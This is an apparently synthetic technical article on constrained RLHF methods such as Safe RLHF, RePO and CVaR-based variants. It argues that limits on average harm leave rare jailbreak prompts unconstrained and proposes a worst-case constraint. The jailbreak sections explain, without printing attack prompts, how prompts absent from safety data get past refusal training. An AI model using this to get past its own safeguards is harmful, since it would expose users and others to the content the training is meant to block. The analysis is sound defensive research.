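# Robust and adversarial constrained optimization as a response to jailbreaks

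## Constrained fine-tuning and jailbreaks

Constrained fine-tuning trains a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a measure of harm below a fixed limit. Developers apply it late in training, to a model that already follows instructions, and measure harm on a large collection of training prompts. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around this kind of training and obtain an answer the model would otherwise decline to give. Robust and adversarial constrained optimization is meant to make the limit hold for jailbreaks too. Training includes a search for the prompts on which the model does the most harm, and the limit also applies to those prompts.

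### The language model as a policy

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It produces a response by drawing a token, appending it to the text, and repeating until it draws an end marker. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) defines a language model as a policy, a function $\pi$ that maps each prompt $x$ to a probability distribution over responses $y$.

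Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts this policy in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses, which gives a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They then show annotators pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model $r(x,y)$ to the answers. The fit uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. In the last phase, a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the policy's weights to raise the expected reward minus a penalty $\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's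 probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy. Without the penalty, training can push the policy towards odd text that the reward model scores too highly.

### Separate scores for help and harm

A single reward has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response answers fully and in an organized way, while another declines and points out the legal risks. An annotator who must pick the better response has to decide privately how much harm to accept for a given amount of help, and other annotators will decide differently.

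Dai and colleagues therefore asked their annotators to rank each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and to label each response safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. *BeaverTails* (2023) had already separated the two rankings. Agreement between annotators was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. The gain is modest, and agreement is still low enough to show how much both scores depend on judgement.

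The harmlessness data train a cost model $c(x,y)$, a learned function that scores how harmful a response is. Write $y_w$ for the more harmful response of a pair, $y_l$ for the less harmful one, and $s=+1$ or $-1$ for the label "harmful" or "harmless". The loss for the pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_w)-c(x,y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,c(x,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,c(x,y_l)\big).$$

The difference in the first term ranks responses by harm. The two label terms push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. This gives the scale the fixed point that a limit needs. An ordinary reward model has no such point, because adding 10 to every reward leaves every preference unchanged.

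The resulting cost models measure harm imperfectly. Across three rounds of training, they ranked between 74% and 76% of test pairs correctly. The sign of the predicted cost correctly classified 95.62% of responses as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only about 85% in the next two. A limit on $c$ therefore limits actual harm only as far as the cost model tracks it.

### The constrained problem

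Let $D$ be the distribution of training prompts and $C(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[c(x,y)]$ the expected cost on prompt $x$. Safe RLHF then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[C(x)]\le d.$$

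The threshold $d$ follows the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025); the original paper writes the same threshold as $-d$.

Dai and colleagues began with a much stronger constraint, $c(x,y)\le 0$ for every prompt in the distribution and every response the policy can give. They relaxed it because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that all possible responses are safe, and Du and colleagues give much the same reason for relaxing it in their own work. Another obstacle is that a language model's usual output layer gives every token a probability above zero, so every harmful string has some chance of appearing. The relaxed version avoids this obstacle by averaging over the responses to each prompt, but it also averages over prompts, so low values of $c$ on many prompts can hide high values on a few.

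This is an instance of a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, set out the definition, following Altman's work of 1999. A CMDP has states, actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and one or more cost functions. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected cumulative reward among those whose expected cumulative cost stays within a budget, with a separate budget for each cost. For fine-tuning on prompts, the pieces match up like this:

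| CMDP | Fine-tuning a language model |
| --- | --- |
| Starting state | a prompt drawn from $D$ |
| State | the prompt and the response so far |
| Action | the next token |
| Transition | append the token; the end marker closes the episode |
| Reward and cost | zero until the last token, then $r(x,y)$ and $c(x,y)$ |
| Budget | the threshold $d$ |

Because the cost arrives all at once at the end, the cumulative cost without discounting is simply $c(x,y)$. The transitions contain no chance at all, since appending a token to a text always gives the same longer text. A robot on an icy floor faces an uncertain environment at every step, which is the usual concern of robust CMDPs, where the environment may be the worst in a stated set. A language model answering a single message meets its environment once, in the prompt. (In a conversation of several turns, the user's later messages would be transitions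 as well, but Safe RLHF covers single turns only.)

### The primal-dual loop

Few reinforcement learning algorithms handle a constraint directly, so the standard step is to move it into the objective with a price attached:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]-\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[C(x)]-d\Big),\qquad\lambda\ge 0.$$

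The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of reward needed to offset one unit of cost. Training changes the policy to raise $L$ and changes $\lambda$ to lower it. When the policy's cost exceeds the limit, a higher $\lambda$ lowers $L$, so $\lambda$ rises; when the cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls.

With $\lambda$ held fixed, what remains is ordinary RLHF with the reward $r-\lambda c$. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, write down the best policy for that case:

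$$\pi^*_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)\big)\Big).$$

At $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, adding 0.1 to the cost of a response divides its relative probability by about 2.7. Liu and colleagues also prove strong duality, meaning that solving for the best multiplier gives the same optimal value as the original constrained problem. Their proof assumes the policy can be any distribution over responses. In practice, training only adjusts the weights of a network, so the training loop has a weaker guarantee than the theorem provides.

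One pass through the loop runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of prompts from $D$ and sample responses from the current policy.
2. Score the responses with $r$ and $c$ and estimate the mean cost $\hat{C}$. Dai and colleagues keep a moving average of the cost model's outputs, which smooths out noise between batches.
3. Raise $\lambda$ if $\hat{C}$ is above $d$ and lower it if $\hat{C}$ is below.
4. Update the policy with PPO, giving the reward a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and the cost a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

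The textbook rule for step 3 adds $\alpha(\hat{C}-d)$ to $\lambda$, with $\alpha$ a small step size, and cuts the result off at zero. Dai and colleagues update the logarithm, which keeps $\lambda$ positive without a cut-off:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\hat{C}_k-d).$$

Their second round of training used $d=-3$, $\lambda_0=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.04$. If the mean cost is $-1$, the average response is on the harmless side of zero but still 2 above the limit $d$. The update adds $0.04\times0.5\times2=0.04$ to $\ln\lambda$, so $\lambda$ rises from 0.5 to $0.5\,e^{0.04}\approx0.520$, and the weight of the cost in the PPO step rises from 33.3% to 34.2%. If the next estimate is $-5$, which is 2 below the limit, $\lambda$ falls to about 0.499.

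Each update changes $\lambda$ only slightly. If the mean cost stayed at $-1$, $\lambda$ would take thirteen updates to pass 1. The rule also uses only the mean cost to set a single $\lambda$ for all prompts.

Dai and colleagues also tested fixing the weight in advance instead of adapting it during training, using seven values between 0.01 and 100. At 0.5 and below, or 5 and above, training improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, were still lower than the adaptive multiplier's.

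### Safe RLHF in 2023

The experiment started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model that gave harmful responses to about half of the test prompts. The team at Peking University ran the pipeline three times, each time collecting new preference data, training new reward and cost models, and running PPO. They named the resulting models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3.

The prompts for the first round came mainly from public safety datasets. As training went on, the model answered most of them safely, which left little for it to learn from. So before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model by hand and added the successful prompts to the training set. In some of the failures they found, the model declined the request but supplied the harmful information anyway. Searching for inputs on which the current model fails and then training on them is the basic procedure of adversarial training,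 though here people did the search.

Human annotators flagged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses on the evaluation set as harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Beaver-v3 also scored higher on helpfulness, by 363.86 Elo points in human comparisons and 244.91 in GPT-4's (Elo is the chess rating system, fitted here to wins between models). Its lower harm rate therefore did not come from refusing every request.

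It is less clear how well Beaver-v3 would resist attackers. The evaluation set included a held-out tenth of the red-team prompts from each phase, which makes it harder than a set of plain harmful questions. But the same researchers wrote these prompts and the training attacks, and they wrote the prompts against earlier versions of the model. The 2.45% rate was measured on a fixed list of prompts, and nobody in that evaluation kept adjusting prompts to Beaver-v3 until one succeeded.

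Liu and colleagues independently sampled 2,000 prompts from the BeaverTails test set and generated five responses to each with Beaver-v1, which gives some idea of the spread behind such averages. The mean cost was $-11.64$, well below a limit of zero, with a spread of 10.14. The mean reward was 0.39, compared with 1.78 for a Llama-2 model that had only supervised fine-tuning, but the two started from different base models, so the comparison is loose. These results suggest that the first round made the model safer than the limit required, and may have made it less helpful.

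Most later work has kept the same problem but changed how to solve it. Liu and colleagues replaced PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy straight from preference pairs, and reached a reward of 4.26 at a mean cost of $-0.58$. Du and colleagues cut the number of models to train from three to two. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, extended the approach to models that handle images as well as text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades off reward and cost while the model generates text, without changing the model's weights.

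### Jailbreaks and the people who write them

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack in terms of a prompt $P$ that asks for something the model's safety training taught it to avoid. The attack is an attempt to get an on-topic response to $P$ by submitting a modified prompt $P'$. The paper's attacks succeeded on over 96% of the requests tested, including all 32 taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, the kind of material that had informed the safety training of GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

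One of their two explanations bears directly on constrained fine-tuning. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand and act on some prompts that look like nothing in its safety data. The distribution $D$ defined above gives these prompts little or no probability, so a limit on the average over $D$ places almost no restriction on how the model responds to them. The other explanation is that a prompt can make a model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to avoid harm. Researchers still sort attacks into these two categories, as in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026).

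Whether a model resists jailbreaks depends on what the attacker can do, which a threat model specifies. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. In Wei and colleagues' threat model, the attacker works through a chat window. They can keep revising a prompt based on the replies, but they cannot see the weights or the training data, change the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or edit earlier messages. Someone who has downloaded an open model can do much more, including computing how each token of a prompt affects the output.

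Attacks are usually measured by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a response judged harmful. ASR depends on how responses are judged. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic response as a success without checking its accuracy, so their figures measure how often refusal fails, and the responses could be useful to an attacker less often than that. ASR also depends on how results from different attacks are combined. Chen and colleagues report an average over nine attack methods, but an attacker who can try all nine on each request will succeed at least as often as the best single method, and so at least as often as the average.

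### Adversarial training

Computer vision met this problem earlier, in images with changes too small to notice that made a classifier give the wrong label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights, $L$ the loss, and $S$ the set of changes the attacker may make, such as those that shift no pixel by more than a small amount. The inner maximization finds the change that raises the current network's loss the most. The outer minimization trains the network on the changed image. Adversarial training alternates between these two steps.

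If the loss is small for every change in $S$, no attack within $S$ can succeed, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Whether this guarantee holds depends on the inner search finding the worst case. Mądry and colleagues ran their search from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as good evidence that gradient-based search comes close to the maximum, but granted that it could miss isolated worse points. Accuracy under the strongest attacks they tested was still 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, so a well-run search does not by itself produce a robust network.

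The search is harder for prompts than for images. An image can be changed slightly in the direction of the gradient, but a token can only be swapped for another token, and no simple distance measure separates a harmless rewording from an attack. Constrained fine-tuning also has two scores, a reward and a cost, while the classifier has one loss. The attacker would search for prompts that raise the cost $C(x)$, while the reward would still be averaged over the ordinary prompts in $D$.

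## What a limit on average cost promises and what it leaves open

A limit on average cost protects a group of prompts only in proportion to how common that group is in $D$. The simplest case has costs between 0 and 1, for example the probability that a response is harmful. Take any set $A$ of prompts with probability $p$ under $D$, and write $C_A$ for the mean cost on that set. Prompts outside $A$ add zero or more to the average, so

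$$p\,C_A\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[C(x)]\;\le\;d,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad C_A\le\frac{d}{p}.$$

Suppose the limit is 1%. If a fifth of the training prompts concern medicines, the mean cost on those prompts is at most 5%. For a set that makes up 1% of $D$, the bound is 1, which is already the maximum cost. A policy can therefore give a harmful response, with cost 1, to every prompt in such a set, or in any rarer one, and still meet the limit if its cost on all other prompts is 0. For the 1% set, the mean cost is then exactly 1%.

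A lower limit helps, but it must be very low to protect rare sets of prompts. If a certain style of role-play prompt makes up one in 10,000 training prompts, keeping the harm rate on those prompts below 10% through the average alone takes a limit of 0.001%, or one harmful response per 100,000 prompts overall. Once the model is public, an attacker can send only role-play prompts, because $p$ describes the training data and doesn't restrict what users type. Users' prompts can also differ from the training data without an attacker. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, which sets its multiplier on a small calibration set, warns that the result may be sensitive to differences between those prompts and the ones users send.

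The constraint also averages over responses. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of responding harmfully to a particular prompt. A user who sends that prompt 100 times gets at least one harmful response with probability $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

### When harmless responses offset harmful ones

Safe RLHF's costs can fall below zero, which makes the limit weaker still. The bound above relied on the prompts outside $A$ adding zero or more. If costs can go as low as $-m$, the bound becomes

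$$C_A\le\frac{d+(1-p)\,m}{p}.$$

Suppose a policy has a cost of $-1$ on 90% of prompts and $+5$ on the other 10%. Its mean cost is $-0.9+0.5=-0.4$, which meets a threshold of zero even though one prompt in ten gets a harmful response. If the cost on the 90% fell to $-10$, the same threshold would allow a mean cost of 90 on the other 10%.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) named this effect safety compensation and illustrated it with two prompts whose costs are $-10$ and $+5$. A refusal that the cost model scores at $-15$ is hardly three times as harmless as one it scores at $-5$, but it offsets three times as much harm elsewhere.

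The primal-dual loop adds to the problem because, at a mean cost of $-0.4$, it lowers $\lambda$ and gives reward more weight. Peng and colleagues started with a model whose mean cost was already below zero while nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training it further under the average constraint did not make it safer.

They also found that after Safe RLHF training, Llama3.2-3B, a small open model, had a mean cost of $-6.92$, but only 76.74% of its responses had a cost of zero or less. The Safe RLHF model built on Alpaca-7B did better, with 90.58% at a mean of $-12.50$. The evaluation used the cost model from Safe RLHF's first round, so the training signal could detect the responses with a positive cost. Any failures that the cost model misses would be additional.

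### Firmer limits on the average

Training estimates the mean cost from a sample, so the true mean may exceed the limit $d$ even when the estimate is below it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this sampling error with a method called HC-RLHF. The method guarantees that the probability of returning a policy whose mean cost exceeds $d$ is at most $\delta$, which the developer chooses.

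1. Split the prompts into a training part and a held-out part.
2. Train for reward under the constraint $\hat{C}+K(\delta)\,\hat{S}\le d$, where $\hat{S}$ is the standard deviation of the sampled costs and $K(\delta)$ sets a safety margin. The margin is larger than the final test requires, because repeated checks on the same training prompts make a policy look safer than it is.
3. Score responses to the $m$ held-out prompts and compute an upper bound on the mean, $U=\hat{C}+t_{1-\delta,m-1}\,\hat{S}/\sqrt{m}$, with $t$ taken from Student's t-distribution.
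4. Return the policy if $U\le d$. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and leave the developer to decide whether to go back to the base model.

Suppose the held-out costs have a mean of $-0.6$ and a standard deviation of 10, about the spread that Liu and colleagues found for Beaver-v1. With a limit of zero and $\delta=5\%$, 1,000 held-out prompts give $U\approx-0.08$ and the policy passes. With 500 prompts, $U\approx+0.14$ and it fails. The bound assumes that the sample mean is roughly normal, a reasonable approximation in large samples but a slower one to take hold if a few costs are extreme. (The paper also gives a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which needs bounded costs instead.)

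According to the paper, its method produced safe models with high probability in tests on three models with between 1.5 and about 3 billion parameters, and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness over earlier methods. "Safe" here means that the mean cost under $D$ meets the limit. The policy with costs of $-1$ and $+5$ would pass easily. With 1,000 held-out prompts in those proportions, $U$ is about $-0.31$. More data makes the developer surer of the average but doesn't stop low costs on some prompts from offsetting high costs on others.

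A second problem is that the 95% confidence applies to a threshold with no built-in link to harm, because Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons, without the label terms that give Safe RLHF's costs a fixed zero.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also keeps the average but stops adjusting the multiplier. It solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\max\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]-d,\;0\big)$$

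with $\lambda$ fixed in advance. The penalty is zero while the mean cost stays within the limit, and above the limit it grows with the excess. The paper's theorem concerns a policy $\hat{\pi}$ that solves this problem exactly. If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size and $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, then $\hat{\pi}$ earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the original limit, and its mean cost is at most $d+\epsilon$.

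A short argument gives nearly this result. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy within the limit. It incurs no penalty, so the reward of $\hat{\pi}$ minus its penalty must be at least the reward of $\pi^*$. The excess cost of $\hat{\pi}$ is therefore at most the difference in reward between the two policies divided by $\lambda$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, that difference is at most $R_{\max}$ and the stated condition is enough. If rewards can go down to $-R_{\max}$, as the theorem allows, the difference can reach $2R_{\max}$, and $\lambda$ has to be twice as large.

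The theorem assumes an exact solution, and that assumption matters more than the constant. PPO on a neural network is not guaranteed to find one. With $R_{\max}=10$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the theorem requires a $\lambda$ of at least 1,000, whereas the experiments use a moderate fixed value and never compute $R_{\max}$. Even in theory, the certificate covers only the mean cost under $D$. The paper states that it enforces safety in expectation because a limit on every sample would make training brittle. Its costs lie between 0 and 1, so the $d/p$ bound applies in full, and the certificate gives no guarantee against a jailbreak that is rare in $D$.

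The method also changes the cost model, and this change may account for much of the improvement. A prompt with $k$ responses gives $k(k-1)/2$ pairs to rank but only $k$ safety labels. With enough responses, the ranking terms can push the cost of a harmless response above zero just because another response is more harmless. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* therefore trains a plain classifier on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe. On XSTest, a benchmark of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with innocent ones containing alarming words, the classifier scored 0.96 on the new policy's responses, while Safe RLHF's cost model scored 0.32.

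The jailbreak comparison used 120 prompts from the researchers' own test set. The new policy gave 14 unsafe responses and Safe RLHF gave 98. Several features of the design make that gap hard to interpret:

- The new method's cost model did the scoring, and the new policy had trained against that same model.
- The two policies differ in both penalty and cost model, so the result cannot show which change helped.
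- The list was fixed, and nobody revised a prompt after seeing it fail.
- At least one prompt on display as a jailbreak is a plain request, to describe how to launder money through a business.

Human judges saw a smaller difference, though on a broader set of 1,172 prompts that included jailbreaks. They preferred the new policy for harmlessness in 677 cases and Safe RLHF in 455, with 40 ties. The new policy's harmlessness win rates against two other baselines were 52% and 51%. The authors expect that the model may stop being safe as jailbreaks evolve.

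### Limits on the tail

A constraint can also apply to the worst outcomes instead of the overall mean. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the mean cost over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of outcomes. In the example with costs of $-1$ and $+5$, CVaR at level 0.9 is 5, so the policy violates a limit of zero on CVaR.

If CVaR is at most $d$, then every set of prompts with probability of at least $1-\alpha$ has a mean cost of at most $d$, since no set that large can be worse on average than the worst $1-\alpha$ of outcomes. This holds even if costs can be negative. For a rarer set, with costs between 0 and 1, the bound is

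$$C_A\le\frac{(1-\alpha)\,d}{p}.$$

With $d=1\%$ and $\alpha=0.99$, a model can still fail completely on one prompt in 10,000, compared with one in 100 under a limit on the mean. This hundredfold improvement depends entirely on $\alpha$. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model that accepts different values of $\alpha$ at inference time, but it leaves open how to choose the value and finds no generally accepted procedure for doing so in other fields that use CVaR.

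Outcomes vary for two reasons, the prompt and the response, and a risk measure can apply to either. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, apply it to the response, token by token. Write $s_t$ for the prompt and response so far and $a_t$ for the next token. The method, RSA, replaces the usual expected future cost with

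$$\tilde{Q}^c(s_t,a_t)=\Phi^{\mu}\big(\tilde{V}^c(s_t,a_t,a_{t+1})\big),\qquad \tilde{V}^c(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_{a_t\sim\pi}\big[\tilde{Q}^c(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

where $a_{t+1}$ is random, $\tilde{V}^c$ at the end of the response is its actual cost, and $\Phi^{\mu}$ is a risk measure such as CVaR, with $\mu$ setting how much weight bad outcomes get. Suppose that after a certain opening, 95% of next tokens lead to a cost of $-10$ and 5% to a cost of $+20$. The mean is $-8.5$. CVaR at level 0.9 is $+5$, because half of the worst tenth costs $+20$ and the other half $-10$. Training under this measure steers the policy away from openings that only occasionally lead somewhere harmful.

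RSA still averages over prompts. Its policy improvement result concerns the expected value of the starting state, with $x$ drawn from $D$, so a rare jailbreak has no more influence than it had in Safe RLHF. The method does reduce a different but real risk, that of an unlucky draw of tokens on an ordinary prompt.

Zhang and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the algorithm keeps each successive policy within its cost limit and never lowers reward. The practical variant trains one model for reward, trains a second from it with a large fixed multiplier, and averages the weights of the two. The proof does not cover the averaged network. The safety tests used 83 red-team prompts from the Safe RLHF study, with the language model DeepSeek-R1 as judge, and 569 multi-turn interactions from the R-Judge benchmark. The paper reports high helpfulness and fewer rare, severe failures, but these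 tests again used fixed lists.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference policy. Their method is called RAD. Let $Q_\pi(q)$ be the $q$-th quantile of cost, the level that a share $q$ of outcomes does not exceed, with outcomes pooled over prompts from $D$ and responses from $\pi$. The aim is first-order stochastic dominance: the new policy's cost should be no higher than the reference's at every quantile. Since many pairs of policies are not comparable in this strict sense, RAD uses the constraint

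$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(q)-Q_{\pi}(q),\,0\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa,$$

where $w$ says how much each quantile counts and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. To make this differentiable, RAD treats the integral as an optimal transport problem (the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another) and solves a smoothed version of it. A multiplier enforces the constraint, as in Safe RLHF.

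The relaxation again allows lower costs on some outcomes to compensate for higher costs on others. The integral adds up the improvements at quantiles where the new policy is better and ignores the quantiles where it is worse. Suppose every reference response has cost 0, and a new policy has cost $-12$ on 90% of outcomes and $+30$ on the rest. With uniform weights the integral is $0.9\times12=10.8$. This satisfies the constraint at $\kappa=10$, the value used in the experiments, even though CVaR at level 0.9 has risen from 0 to 30. The paper proves that the corresponding risk measure falls by at least $\kappa$ if no quantile gets worse. The constraint itself does not prevent quantiles from getting worse, but the paper states that such reversals typically approach zero near convergence.

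Putting all the weight on the worst tenth of outcomes makes the integral zero in this example, and the policy then fails the constraint. But that tenth is taken over everything the policy does under $D$. The policy can still get worse on prompts much rarer than that while the rest of the tail improves.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with a Safe RLHF baseline trained to a matching limit. Under the training cost model, 97% of responses from the CVaR version were safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. The CVaR version had a higher mean cost but lower tail costs, which is the result its weighting is designed to produce. Its responses scored higher on the reward model less often than Safe RLHF's did. Two of the seven weightings did no better than the baseline's share of safe responses, with uniform weights at 92% and a weighting on a single quantile at 88%.

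On HarmBench, a red-teaming benchmark not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%. Those figures varied by about 7 points between training runs, so the difference could easily be chance. A version with exponential weighting had a clearer lead, 28.0% to 19.9%.

### A limit on every pair

Peng and colleagues go back to the strict condition that Dai and colleagues had relaxed, $c(x,y)\le0$ for every prompt and response. Their algorithm, RePO, writes it as

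$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(c(x,y),0)\big].$$

The maximum is now inside the expectation, whereas *Certifiable Safe RLHF* puts it outside. Every negative cost is set to zero before averaging, so harmless responses cannot offset harmful ones. An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero (apart from a set of probability zero). If any harm remains, increasing $\lambda$ can lower the objective without limit, which makes the problem equivalent to the strict one.

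In training, RePO splits each batch by the sign of the cost. Harmless responses contribute only their reward to the update. Harmful ones contribute reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, divided by $1+\lambda$ to keep the scale steady. The penalty weight $\lambda$ then rises by a step size $\alpha$ times the mean rectified cost, so it never falls. If costs are $-1$ on 90% of prompts and $+5$ on 10%, that mean is 0.5 and $\lambda$ rises by $0.5\alpha$. The textbook rule for the average constraint would lower it by $0.4\alpha$. Peng and colleagues do not treat $\lambda$ as a Lagrange multiplier, because strong duality usually needs a policy that meets the constraint with slack, and a constraint this strict may well rule out any such policy.

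Under RePO, the share of Llama3.2-3B responses with a cost of zero or less rose to 91.46%, from 76.74% under Safe RLHF. Mean reward ended slightly above the starting model's, whereas it had dropped under Safe RLHF. On Alpaca-7B, the share was 96.08%. GPT-4, judging a partly different set of prompts, rated 68.60% and 72.03% of RePO's responses safe, compared with 45.91% and 51.16% of Safe RLHF's. RePO's rates are still low enough to suggest that the cost model rates many responses as safe that another judge would not.

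None of these models satisfies the strict constraint. RePO caps $\lambda$ to keep training stable, and a large enough reward can still outweigh a finite penalty for harm. Exact compliance would also require a sampling procedure that cuts off unlikely tokens.

The constraints give different results for the policy with costs of $-1$ and $+5$ when the limit is zero. This comparison assumes that each policy always gives the same response to a given prompt, and that the reference policy's costs are all zero.

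| Constraint | What it limits | Under which distribution | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe RLHF | mean cost | prompts from $D$ | passes at $-0.4$ |
| HC-RLHF | mean cost, with stated confidence | prompts from $D$, checked on a held-out sample | passes at $-0.31$ |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | mean cost, up to $\epsilon$ | prompts from $D$ | passes, no penalty |
| RSA | tail over tokens, mean over prompts | prompts from $D$ | passes at $-0.4$ |
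| RAD, uniform weights | improvement on the reference, ignoring worse quantiles | prompts and responses pooled under $D$ | passes for $\kappa$ up to 0.9 |
| RAD, weight on the worst tenth | improvement in the tail | prompts and responses pooled under $D$ | fails |
| RePO | every prompt and response | the training dataset | fails, penalty $0.5\lambda$ |

### Covering every string on paper

A condition holds almost surely under $D$ if the exceptions have a total probability of zero. Suppose $D$ gives every finite string of tokens a positive probability, as a language model does when it generates prompts by ordinary sampling. Then even one exception would have positive probability, so requiring $C(x)\le d$ almost surely means requiring it for every possible prompt, including every jailbreak. This is a worst-case constraint, defined without reference to an adversary.

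Training and testing use only a sample of possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ different prompts of 100 tokens. For any finite sample of them, two policies could respond identically to every sampled prompt even though one meets the limit everywhere and the other fails on a prompt outside the sample. Tests on the sample cannot distinguish the two policies, and no penalty computed from it can favour the first. If a trained model behaves well on other prompts, it is because the network generalized, which the constraint does not guarantee.

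A large sample can also miss whole families of prompts. If a family has a total probability of one in a million, 30,000 independent draws will include none of its prompts about 97% of the time.

Nearly satisfying the almost-sure constraint does not help much either. Requiring $C(x) \le d$ almost surely is the same as requiring the mean of $\max(C(x)-d,0)$ to be exactly zero. If training stops at a mean excess of 0.001, the $d/p$ argument applies again with 0.001 in place of $d$. For a string with probability $10^{-30}$, the bound on the excess is $10^{27}$, which is too large to restrict anything in practice.

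In practice, $D$ rarely has this full coverage. Peng and colleagues define their strict constraint over a dataset, and a finite dataset gives probability zero to every string it does not contain. A policy could meet the constraint exactly and still fail on any of those strings.

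## Writing the constraint for the worst prompt

A worst-case constraint starts from a set $X$ of prompts that an attacker might send. The developer decides what belongs in $X$, and it can include prompts that $D$ never produces. The goal is then

$$\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x)\le d\;\text{ for every }x\in X,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the Safe RLHF objective, the expected reward minus the KL penalty, averaged over $D$.

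The objective still averages helpfulness over ordinary prompts, but the constraint now limits harm in the worst case over all possible prompts. People who want help mostly send prompts like those in $D$, so a higher average serves them. An attacker needs only one prompt that produces harm, and such a prompt can exist even when average harm is low.

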